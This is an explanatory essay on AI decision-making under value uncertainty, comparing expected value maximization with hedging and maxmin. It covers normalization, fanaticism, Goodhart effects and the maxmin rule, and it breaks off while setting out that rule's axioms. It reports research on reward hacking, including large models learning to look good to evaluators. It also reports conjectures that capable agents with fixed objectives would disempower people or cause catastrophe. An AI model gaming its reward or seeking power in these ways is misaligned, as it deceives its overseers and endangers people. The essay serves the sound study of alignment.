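# Should AI systems hedge across value hypotheses instead of maximizing expected value?

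## Value hypotheses, credences and expected value

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what is good or worth pursuing. Philosophers have studied it mainly in people, and call it moral uncertainty. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that acts on its own needs a standard for ranking the results of its actions, and its designers may not know which standard is right. They could give the system several candidate standards, a probability for each, and a rule for using them all to choose an action. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest average score across the standards, weighted by their probabilities. Critics worry that this can make a good result depend entirely on one standard being right. Some of them would have the system hedge, which means accepting a lower average score so that the result is tolerable whichever standard is right.

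A value hypothesis is a possible answer to the question of what is valuable, written as a function that scores each outcome. An agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability the agent assigns to it, and the agent's credences add up to 1.

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still be uncertain about values. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government deciding whether to tax carbon. The ministers know everything relevant about the tax's effects, including that it would make people now alive worse off and, by slowing climate change, make future people better off on balance. They still don't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present people.

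Doubt about facts and doubt about values often arise together. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can put out only one of two fires. One is in a room with an unconscious patient, and the other is in a room with a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The robot faces a question of fact, how long the blockade will last, and a question of value, whether a duty to rescue the person in immediate danger outweighs the larger number of lives. Szabo and Modgil would lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) when the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict consequences well. The standard treatment instead includes doubt about the blockade in the forecast of outcomes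 and leaves the credence in utilitarianism unchanged.

Szabo and Modgil also use "credence" mainly for the share of a population that endorses a theory, though they note that it can express one individual's confidence. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a population can split 60 to 40 without any member being unsure. Weighting theories by population share is meant to give each group fair influence, while weighting them by confidence is meant to account for the chance of being wrong.

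Value uncertainty also differs from holding several values at once. Someone who is sure that happiness and virtue both matter has one value hypothesis with two terms, while someone who thinks only one of them matters, but can't tell which, has two hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a person's values may be incommensurable, so that no single function captures even one person's view. If they are right, writing each hypothesis as a scoring function already assumes too much. Some developers don't specify values this way. The AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to exercise judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement", and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes good values as care and practical wisdom rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". The formal model is an idealization, but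 it is useful because it lets us work out the consequences of a decision rule exactly.

### The rule and its averaged function

Let the hypotheses be u₁, u₂ and so on, with credences p₁, p₂ and so on. For an action a, E[uᵢ(a)] is the score that hypothesis i gives to the outcome of a, averaged over what might happen. Expected value maximization means choosing the action with the highest value of

V(a) = p₁E[u₁(a)] + p₂E[u₂(a)] + …

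Each E accounts for uncertainty about facts, and the p's represent uncertainty about values. This split assumes that the facts provide no information about which hypothesis is right. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a more general version, which sums over every pair of world state and moral theory and weights each pair by the agent's joint credence in it.

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the agent will learn nothing more about values. Averaging over facts and averaging over hypotheses are both just weighted sums, so the order makes no difference, and the agent can do the hypotheses first. That gives a single function,

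ū(outcome) = p₁u₁(outcome) + p₂u₂(outcome) + …

and the action with the highest V is the action with the highest expected ū. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove this for systems that act over many steps, adapting a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. In their setting an AI infers from a person's behaviour what the person wants, and ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions, which score the states the system passes through. Provided the rewards are bounded, the average can move inside the sum over time steps, and any course of action that is best for the averaged reward function is best for the uncertain agent as well.

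A household robot might have credence 0.7 that its owner cares only about clean floors, worth 10, and credence 0.3 that the owner cares only about quiet, also worth 10. Weighted by credence, clean floors are worth 7 and quiet is worth 3. Unless the robot can learn more about what its owner values, maximizing expected value will lead it to make the same choices as a robot that is certain of those weighted values. So uncertainty about values does not by itself make an expected value maximizer cautious.

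When an agent is still learning its reward function, the credences that weight its candidate reward functions depend on what it observes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines the weighted average using credences that vary with the agent's whole history. It shows that an agent able to influence its own learning can end up sacrificing reward with certainty under every candidate function.

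### Putting the scores on one scale

Adding scores from different hypotheses makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of value in each, and nothing inside a hypothesis guarantees that. A typical value function fixes the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but leaves the zero and the unit open, as with temperature scales. MacAskill and colleagues express this formally by saying that if u represents a theory, then so does ku + c, for any positive k and any c.

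The constant c doesn't affect the decision, since it raises every option by the same amount, but the multiplier k can reverse it. Suppose hypothesis 1 scores two options 10 and 0, and hypothesis 2 scores them 0 and 8. At equal credence, the first option wins, 5 to 4. If every score under hypothesis 2 is doubled, its ranking and the proportions between its gaps stay the same, but the second option wins, 8 to 5. An agent that uses the rule therefore needs an exchange rate between the hypotheses' scores as well as credences in the hypotheses.

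Normalization is the rescaling of value functions so that their scores can be added or compared. Zanetti, a philosopher of science, describes two methods. Ted Lockhart's gives every theory the same minimum and maximum. The method of MacAskill and colleagues gives every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their mean. The two methods can favor different options. For example, suppose that hypothesis 1 (credence 0.48) scores the first of four options at 1 and the others at 0, while hypothesis 2 (credence 0.52) scores the second and third at 1 and the others at 0. The minimum and maximum already match, so under Lockhart's method the second and third options win, 0.52 to 0.48. Equalizing the variances means dividing each function by its standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for hypothesis 1 and 0.5 for hypothesis 2. The first option then wins, 1.11 to 1.04.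 Zanetti suggests treating the choice of scale as another source of uncertainty, by running several normalizations and preferring options that do reasonably well under all of them.

Philosophers dispute whether any such scale corresponds to something real. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* illustrates the doubt with two theories, one on which only happiness has value and one on which only cultivating virtue does. Neither contains a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each gives one of them no value. Any rate must come from outside the theories, and without one, averaging their values would be meaningless. Several philosophers have proposed ways to supply a rate, and each proposal has drawn serious objections. Jacob Ross looks for a pair of outcomes whose difference in value is the same under both theories and uses that difference as the unit. Christian Tarsney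 matches theories on a source of value they share, such as pleasure. MacAskill has argued that choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, is an absolute quantity like electric charge, which exists whatever units people measure it in.

Some comparisons between theories do look secure. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) point to theories that differ in only one respect, such as ordinary utilitarianism and a variant that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. The two agree on the value of everyone else's well-being, which gives them a common scale. MacAskill and Ord concede that average and total utilitarianism may have no common scale, and they defend the expected value rule only where comparison is possible.

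Another difficulty is that some theories rank options without any measure of how much better one is than another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* expresses doubt that such theories deserve any credence. On a purely ordinal view, giving $5,000 to a malaria charity is better than giving $4,999, and both are better than bombing a school, but there is no sense in which the bombing is *much* worse. The paper argues that it is more plausible that some theories have only roughly determinate gaps in value between options, which a range of scores represents better than a single number.

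Builders of AI systems face the same obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes agents trained in simple environments to act with their credence split across ethical theories. It lists, as one technical complication, how to make principled trade-offs between competing reward functions that are not comparable. Bargaining rules can work without a common scale, but maximizing expected value requires one, and the results are only as good as the scale used.

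### MacAskill and Ord's argument

MacAskill and Ord argue for maximizing expected value where theories share a common scale, and they begin by attacking two simpler rules. One is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. The result then depends on how finely the agent divides up the theories. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a rival view. Under this rule, she should act as a utilitarian. But if she notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 percent, she should now follow the rival view, even though the two versions agree about the case in front of her and nothing relevant to it has changed.

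The other simple rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord construct a case in which an agent has credences of 33, 33 and 34 percent in three theories. Following this rule, the agent swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for A′, which is worse than A on all three theories. The rule goes wrong because it uses only each theory's ranking of the options and ignores how much better one option is than another.

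That argument supports counting both probabilities and sizes, but many rules do that. To support expected value in particular, MacAskill and Ord draw an analogy with uncertainty about facts. They argue that people already apply expected value to every other kind of proposition, including necessary truths. For example, a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is worth about $1 to someone who hasn't worked out the digit, even though the digit could not have been different. They also describe a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons and can't tell whether her doubt is about chickens' minds or the meaning of personhood. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have reason to spend heavily on finding out which kind she has, which they find bizarre.

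Zanetti is unconvinced on both counts. Someone torn between moral theories should normally be able to tell that her uncertainty is about moral theories. Risk analysts also treat some kinds of uncertainty differently from others, such as the randomness of a process and ignorance about how it works, so a special rule for values would not be the only exception.

Even if the analogy holds, it supports less than the paper's title suggests. MacAskill and Ord say they are "perfectly open" to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, on which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes, so long as the same theory applies to both facts and values. They defend treating the two alike, and they get from there to plain expected value by assuming, without argument, that it is the standard theory for facts. A designer who wanted an AI to be cautious about values but neutral about facts would have to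 answer their argument, but one who wanted caution about both would not.

### Two meanings of hedging

MacAskill and Ord also say that their approach lets people "hedge our bets", by which they mean that less likely theories count too. This is a weaker sense of hedging than the one that defenders and critics of expected value maximization disagree about. Suppose one act is slightly wrong on a theory with 51 percent credence and fine on a theory with 49 percent, while the alternative is fine on the first theory and gravely wrong on the second. If a slight wrong is a loss of 1 point and a grave wrong is a loss of 10, the expected losses are 0.51 and 4.9, so the agent should choose the first act even though it is wrong on the more probable theory. Maximizing expected value already includes this kind of hedging.

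In the stricter sense, hedging means choosing an option with lower expected value because it does less badly under some value hypotheses. Expected value maximization rules this out by definition. Hedging and maximizing are easy to confuse because an agent that maximizes expected value will often pick a compromise.

The best-known example is the Miners case, which *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, but blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and only the miner lowest down dies. The rescuers should plainly block neither, even though this is certain not to be the best choice given all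 the facts.

Now two value hypotheses take the place of the two possible locations, and three options have the scores (100, 0), (0, 100) and (90, 90), where the first number in each pair is the score under hypothesis 1 and the second is the score under hypothesis 2. At equal credence, the expected values are 50, 50 and 90. The compromise has the highest expected value by 40 points, even though the calculation includes no risk aversion.

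The compromise at (90, 90) wins because its average is high, and its safety plays no part. Zanetti gives a similar example with a compromise at (80, 80) and remarks that choosing it minimizes the risk of picking the worst option. A compromise at (45, 45) would avoid that risk equally well, but an expected value maximizer would reject it for a gamble worth 50. Changing the credences can also make the maximizer reject the compromise. If the compromise stays at (90, 90) but the credence in hypothesis 1 rises to 0.95, the option (100, 0) is worth 95. An agent that still takes the compromise is hedging in the strict sense, because it gives up 5 points of expected value to protect against the 5 percent chance that hypothesis 1 is wrong.

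In the Miners case, the compromise keeps nine-tenths of the best score under both hypotheses. Many decisions about resources have no compromise that good. Suppose an AI has 100 units of a resource to divide between two projects, A and B. It gives credence 0.6 to hypothesis 1, under which each unit spent on A is worth 1 point and each unit spent on B is worth nothing. It gives credence 0.4 to hypothesis 2, under which these values are reversed. Assume that a point means the same under both. Giving everything to A scores (100, 0), an even split scores (50, 50), and a split in proportion to the credences scores (60, 40). Moving a unit from one project to the other always lowers the score under one hypothesis by 1 point and raises it under the other by 1 point.

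## When expected value puts everything on one hypothesis, and when that is dangerous

If x units go to project A, the expected value of the split is 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x. Each unit moved from B to A adds 0.2 points, whether it is the first or the hundredth, so the best choice is to give A everything. That is worth 60, while the split in proportion to the credences is worth 52 and the even split is worth 50. An optimum that puts the whole budget into one use is called a corner solution.

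The credences determine whether A or B gets the budget, but they don't make the split any less extreme. At credence 0.51 in hypothesis 1, the expected value is 49 + 0.02x, so A still gets all 100 units. Lowering that credence by two percentage points, to 0.49, changes the expected value to 51 − 0.02x and moves all 100 units to B.

A small error in credence that triggers this jump loses little expected value. Suppose the agent acts on a credence of 0.51 when the evidence supports 0.49. It takes an option worth 49 points when the best was worth 51, so it loses 2 points. Such a small change can reverse the choice because the two options are almost equally good near the tipping point. Anyone who finds the jump alarming must care about something besides expected value, such as the score of zero that the agent accepts under one of its hypotheses.

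### The shape of the frontier

A graph shows when maximizing expected value puts everything on one hypothesis. Each option is a point, with its score under hypothesis 1 on the horizontal axis and its score under hypothesis 2 on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points where raising either score requires lowering the other. Options with equal expected value lie on a straight line with slope −p₁/p₂. Maximizing expected value means sliding this line outward and choosing the last feasible point it touches.

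In the 100-unit example, the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). A sliding line with a different slope last touches it at one end. The slopes match only at equal credence, when every split has an expected value of 50. If the frontier bends inward, making compromises worse than they would be on a straight line, expected value is highest at an end whatever the credences.

A frontier that bulges outward gives a different result. Suppose that x units spent on A are worth √x under hypothesis 1, and that B has the same diminishing returns under hypothesis 2. The best split is then proportional to the squares of the credences. At credence 0.6, A gets about 69 units. It gets 52 units at credence 0.51 and 48 at 0.49, so the same change in credence that earlier moved the whole budget moves only four units here. The agent is still maximizing expected value, and it divides the budget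 because the first units spent on each project do more good than the last ones. The compromise at (90, 90) in the variant of the Miners case is similar, since it lies far outside the line between the two extremes. An agent choosing among these three options picks an extreme only if its credence in one hypothesis is above 0.9.

### Capture by high stakes

Maximizing expected value can also put everything on one option because one hypothesis assigns much larger values than the other. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in a hypothesis under which each unit spent on A is worth 1 point, and credence 0.01 in a hypothesis under which each unit spent on B is worth 1,000. Weighted by credence, a unit is worth 0.99 on A and 10 on B, so the whole budget goes to B, even though the agent considers the hypothesis favoring B 99 percent likely to be false. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Diminishing returns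 barely change the result. Even with the square-root returns used above, A gets only about 1 of the 100 units.

Normalization helps because rescaling both hypotheses to the same range removes the factor of 1,000, and A then has the higher expected value. But rescaling also removes real differences in stakes. Suppose the two hypotheses agree on how much a person's well-being is worth, but under the second, a thousand times as many beings count. The factor of 1,000 is then part of the second hypothesis, and removing it changes the hypothesis.

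An exchange rate that works at first can also fail later. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers an objective that adds total well-being to average well-being, at a rate that looks sensible for the present population. If new technology made a far larger population possible, the total could grow so much that the average would no longer affect the choice. The more an AI system can change the world, the less its designers can rely on a scale they chose for the present world.

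### The corridor robot

Putting everything on one hypothesis can be the right choice. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot in a corridor with a left, a centre and a right square. One possible reward function gives the robot 1 point for each turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives it 1 point for each turn on the right square. The robot has 50.1 percent credence in the left reward and 49.9 percent in the right, and it can't learn anything more. To maximize expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

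Suppose an adviser cares only about the right reward and has to recommend a policy before knowing which function the robot will find more probable. Each function is equally likely to be the more probable one. If the robot commits to the more probable function, the right reward has an even chance of getting almost every turn. If the robot goes back and forth, the right reward gets less than half the turns, because the robot wastes some of them on the centre square. The adviser should recommend committing, and so should an adviser who cares only about the left reward. The two advisers disagree only after they learn which function is more probable.

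The argument depends on linear rewards. For an adviser who simply counts turns, an even chance of 1,000 turns is worth exactly as much as 500 turns for certain, and the turns wasted in crossing break the tie. It also depends on the even odds. Armstrong lists the conditions under which people needn't worry much about such corners:

- The agent averages over all its reward functions and doesn't simply maximize the most probable one. These come to the same thing in the corridor, but not when a good compromise exists. In one variant, a square is worth 0.7 per turn under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. Its expected value is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so the averaging robot goes to the compromise.
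- The true function is among the candidates, and nothing pushes its probability down. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet. Learning methods usually favour simple explanations, and a crude stand-in for human values is simpler than the values themselves.
- The agent normalizes the functions. Otherwise its effort goes to whichever functions are easy to satisfy and not too improbable.
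- The functions include any diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less, at a rate of 1/(log n + 1) after n turns, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever its credences.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because designers may not know how fast returns diminish. A commenter on the post suggested that if the agent averages over several guesses about this rate, the guess with the slowest decline will dominate. Armstrong proposed normalizing again.

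The advisers can also agree in advance to a choice that turns out to be harmful under one of the rewards. In another variant, one square is worth 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, and another square is the reverse. The robot goes to the first square, which is worse under the right reward than doing nothing. Both advisers would still have recommended this in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7. Armstrong expects such conflicts between, for example, the goal of keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

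### Values that are missing or outvoted

Putting everything on one hypothesis is dangerous only if something else also goes wrong. The usual argument is that an AI's hypotheses will omit or underweight part of what matters, that hard optimization will find the options where the hypotheses are most mistaken, and that the result will be terrible. Each claim needs separate support.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves out something people value. In its model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but resources are limited. Each attribute has a minimum level. An agent maximizes a proxy for people's true values that depends on only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still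 above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and, if the lowest level is zero, none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

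The theorem also applies to an agent with many value hypotheses if none of them includes community well-being, because their average then omits it too. If even one hypothesis with positive credence includes it, the average does too, and the theorem no longer applies. However, a corner solution can still allocate nothing to community well-being.

Hedging does not protect a value that is missing from every hypothesis. Suppose the score under every hypothesis rises with the same attributes and does not depend on any others. The same is then true of the lowest score across the hypotheses, so an agent that maximizes the lowest score will drive the missing attributes to their minimum, just as an expected value maximizer will.

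A value can also be among the agent's hypotheses and still have no effect on its choice. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) points out that the credence in a hypothesis sets the rate at which the agent trades its score against the others, and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it. In the worst case, a hypothesis needs a credence above one half to be guaranteed any influence. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that the true hypothesis has credence 0.4, and that all the others agree with one another. An option that scores 0 on the true hypothesis and 1 on the rest has an expected value of 0.6. An option that scores 1 on the true hypothesis and 0.3 on the rest has an expected value of 0.58. The agent therefore takes the first option, which has no real value.

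Such a sharp conflict may be rare, because hypotheses that are credible because they fit the same evidence about people should agree on a good deal. Demski accepts this but expects them to agree most about familiar plans and diverge on unusual ones, where there is more room for very high average scores. Armstrong, replying to Demski's post, says that the threshold of one half applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function instead drops steeply when something essential runs out, a small amount of resources is enough to keep its score high. The agent might then have an option that scores 0.8 on the true hypothesis and 0.95 on the rest. The expected value of that option is 0.89, compared with 0.6 for ignoring the true hypothesis. Armstrong's reply works only if the agent's version of the true hypothesis includes the steep drop.

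### Errors that grow under optimization

Even a value function that leaves nothing out will contain errors, and maximizing it favours options it overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection by score.

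The regressional effect comes from random error. If each score is the true value plus a random error, the option with the highest score probably has both a high value and a positive error, so its value is predictably lower than its score. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For example, if 100 options are all worth 50 and the agent's scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest score will be about 75 on average.

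The agent loses nothing in that example because all the options are equally good. The curse causes bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose that options are worth 50 on average, and that past experience suggests only one-fifth of an unfamiliar option's estimated lead over that average is real, compared with nine-tenths of a familiar option's. The agent should then expect an unfamiliar option with a score of 80 to be worth about 56, and a familiar option with a score of 65 to be worth about 63.5. An agent that makes this correction before maximizing will choose the familiar option. Proper expected value maximization includes this correction, so the optimizer's curse is not by itself a reason to hedge. Demski once thought that such corrections dealt with the regressional effect completely, but later withdrew the claim because they work only if the agent's assumptions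 about the errors are right.

The extremal effect is harder to correct. A score that tracks value well among ordinary options may stop doing so among extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. The link between measured wind speed and damage then changes at the top of the scale, and readings from ordinary days won't reveal the change.

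*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a rare, bad option gets the highest score. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. Two are common and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has true quality 0.4. The reward puts a weight of 0.6 on true quality and 0.4 on an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward, even though the reward ranks the two common answers correctly.

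With the same numbers, an agent with credence 0.6 in the true value function still picks the option with the lowest true value, because the irrelevant feature varies over a range of 0.8 and true quality over a range of only 0.5. If the agent rescales both to run from 0 to 1, the best answer wins, 0.6 to 0.4.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing the wrong reward does harm. In small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, they trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from a true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agents optimized the proxy harder.

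Their explanation uses the same geometry as the 100-unit example. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces and corners. While training moves the policy through the interior, the true reward rises along with the proxy, provided the two rewards point in broadly similar directions. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face toward a corner, and the true reward may fall from then on.

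Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires a limit on how far the proxy reward could be from the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule protects against every reward function within the limit, even though about four in five experiments showed no fall without it.

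Developers of language models face this problem when they train against reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues. As training moves a language model away from its starting point, true reward at first grows with the square root of the distance, and later stalls or declines. Aouad and colleagues asked how far training can usefully go with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the distance (the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), the gain in true reward grows roughly as

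√min(log M, K)

To test this, they treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 9 percent. This supports Demski's 2019 suspicion that knowing more about what is valuable makes it safe to optimize harder, but only up to a limit.

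True reward doesn't always fall when a system optimizes a proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the answers to the length limit, which is a corner solution in practice, but the harm was wasted effort. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that with an imperfect proxy, true reward can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. If the only error is a constant added to every score, the proxy ranks all outputs correctly and optimizing it does no harm. The danger depends on whether the errors are larger for the options that optimization favours.

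### How bad the corner is

Most of these experiments show wasted effort or a modest loss, and the argument that the harm could be catastrophic rests mainly on theory. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that large models exploiting a flawed reward rarely fail completely at the task and more often learn to look good to the evaluator.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

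The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions don't capture the problem well. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below zero, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing the incomplete objective was better than doing nothing. The theorem's first condition holds in this example, but the second doesn't, because beauty can't fall below zero. The first condition also excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get, although an incomplete proxy can plainly do harm under such a function too.

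Neth's simpler condition, Actual Balance, holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. It requires only a ranking of worlds, and many people would accept it for things such as friendship or freedom. Armstrong makes a similar point with a universe that has twice as much friendship and no fun, which few people would consider as good as one with both.

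Actual Balance supports the claim that optimizing an incomplete objective eventually does harm, but it doesn't indicate how soon or how much. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, but they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. If they are right, the harmless failures of weaker systems are poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

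### Eckersley's case against complete rankings

The arguments so far assume that a correct value function exists and that the agent may fail to find it. Eckersley doubts that a satisfactory one exists for decisions about who will live and how well. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions that most people find wrong. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

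Such proofs arrange possible worlds in a cycle. One plausible principle requires the second world to be better than the first, another requires the third to be better than the second, and so on, until the last principle requires the first world to be better than the last world. No ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley takes this as a reason for uncertainty and calculates the minimum amount. Every ranking violates at least one of the n principles, so across the rankings an agent considers possible, the principles' probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is about 17 percent for a cycle of six principles.

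Eckersley concludes that AI systems should not maximize a complete ranking when the stakes are high. A system could instead act only when its best option is ahead by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

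Having credences in several value hypotheses isn't enough to give an agent this benefit. If the agent maximizes expected value and has nothing more to learn about values, it still acts on one averaged function. That function gives a complete ranking, so it violates at least one of the principles in every such cycle. Eckersley's second conjecture holds only if the agent's uncertainty changes what it does, for instance by making it ask for help.

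The impossibility results are also weaker evidence of danger than the theorems about missing attributes. They show that every complete ranking has some consequence most people dislike, but one of those rankings could still be right, and some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Incomplete rankings have a problem too, because an agent still has to act when neither option ranks higher. Eckersley suggests waiting, asking, choosing at random or doing more research, and admits that none of these is ideal.

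### Are the inputs to blame?

Defenders of expected value can accept nearly all of this evidence and blame the inputs. In their view, designers should add the true value function if it is missing, raise its credence if that is too low, and include diminishing returns in the function where they occur. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains why this would be enough in principle. If an agent's beliefs captured all the available information about its goals, it would do best by maximizing expected utility, because it would already have allowed for any overestimate it could foresee. It might still be unlucky, but no other rule could use its information better.

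According to the report, real agents probably won't have such beliefs. Prior probabilities are hard to specify, and computing with them exactly may be impossible. The options that look best also tend to be far from those the designers have data on. The report concludes that an agent will always depend heavily on its prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is.

Demski makes the same point about the claim that maximizing expected value is the best anyone can do. The claim would be true if the right value function had been drawn at random from the agent's distribution, or if the distribution expressed someone's exact uncertainty. A real AI system will have only a rough distribution that its builders hope is good enough. If each value function in that distribution is slightly wrong, their average is probably slightly wrong too. Demski sees no reason to think the average is safe to maximize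 without limit when the individual functions are not.

In the comments below the post, Armstrong proposes defining human preferences as the output of a specified process and including every function that process could produce. The set would then contain the right answer by definition, but it would have to be enormous. Demski would prefer methods that still work when the right answer is missing. Another commenter argues that the true function needn't be in the set, as long as each plan it would rule out scores badly under at least one hypothesis, because a sensible agent would then stop and ask. Demski replies that at some point asking further questions will stop being worthwhile, and that an agent that averages across hypotheses can go ahead with a plan that some of them still rate badly.

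The defenders are right that better inputs would remove the problem, but a designer has to choose a rule now, for inputs that will contain undiscovered errors. Critics of expected value have to apply the same test to hedging, which would use the same imperfect hypotheses. Hedging can't protect a value that every hypothesis leaves out. It is more useful when the right hypothesis is present but the others outweigh it, as when the true hypothesis had credence 0.4 and the agent preferred an option with an expected value of 0.6 to one with 0.58. A rule that gave extra weight to low scores could choose the second option, which would lower expected value by 0.02 and raise the score under the true hypothesis from 0 to 1.

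## Maxmin: choosing by the least favourable credences

Maxmin gives extra weight to low scores. An agent that follows it uses a set of admissible credences instead of a single one. The agent finds each option's lowest expected value across that set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Economists developed the rule for uncertainty about facts, partly to make sense of an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961.

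*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. People typically prefer to bet that a ball drawn at random will be black rather than red, and that it will be "red or yellow" rather than "black or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first makes sense only if black is more likely than red. In the second pair, a yellow ball wins either way, so the choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black. In both preferred bets, the bettor knows the chance of winning, which is one-third for black and two-thirds for "red or yellow". The other two bets involve ambiguity, or uncertainty about which probabilities to use.

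A set of probabilities does fit these choices. Suppose the bettor thinks the urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 50 red balls. The chance of red could be as low as 1/4, below the known 1/3 for black. The chance of "black or yellow" could be as low as 7/12, below the known 2/3 for "red or yellow". A bettor who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning makes both of the usual choices.

### The axioms behind the rule

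In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986, published in a journal in 1989) worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Most of their axioms are standard. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it isn't indifferent among all options. If one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world, the agent ranks it at least as high.

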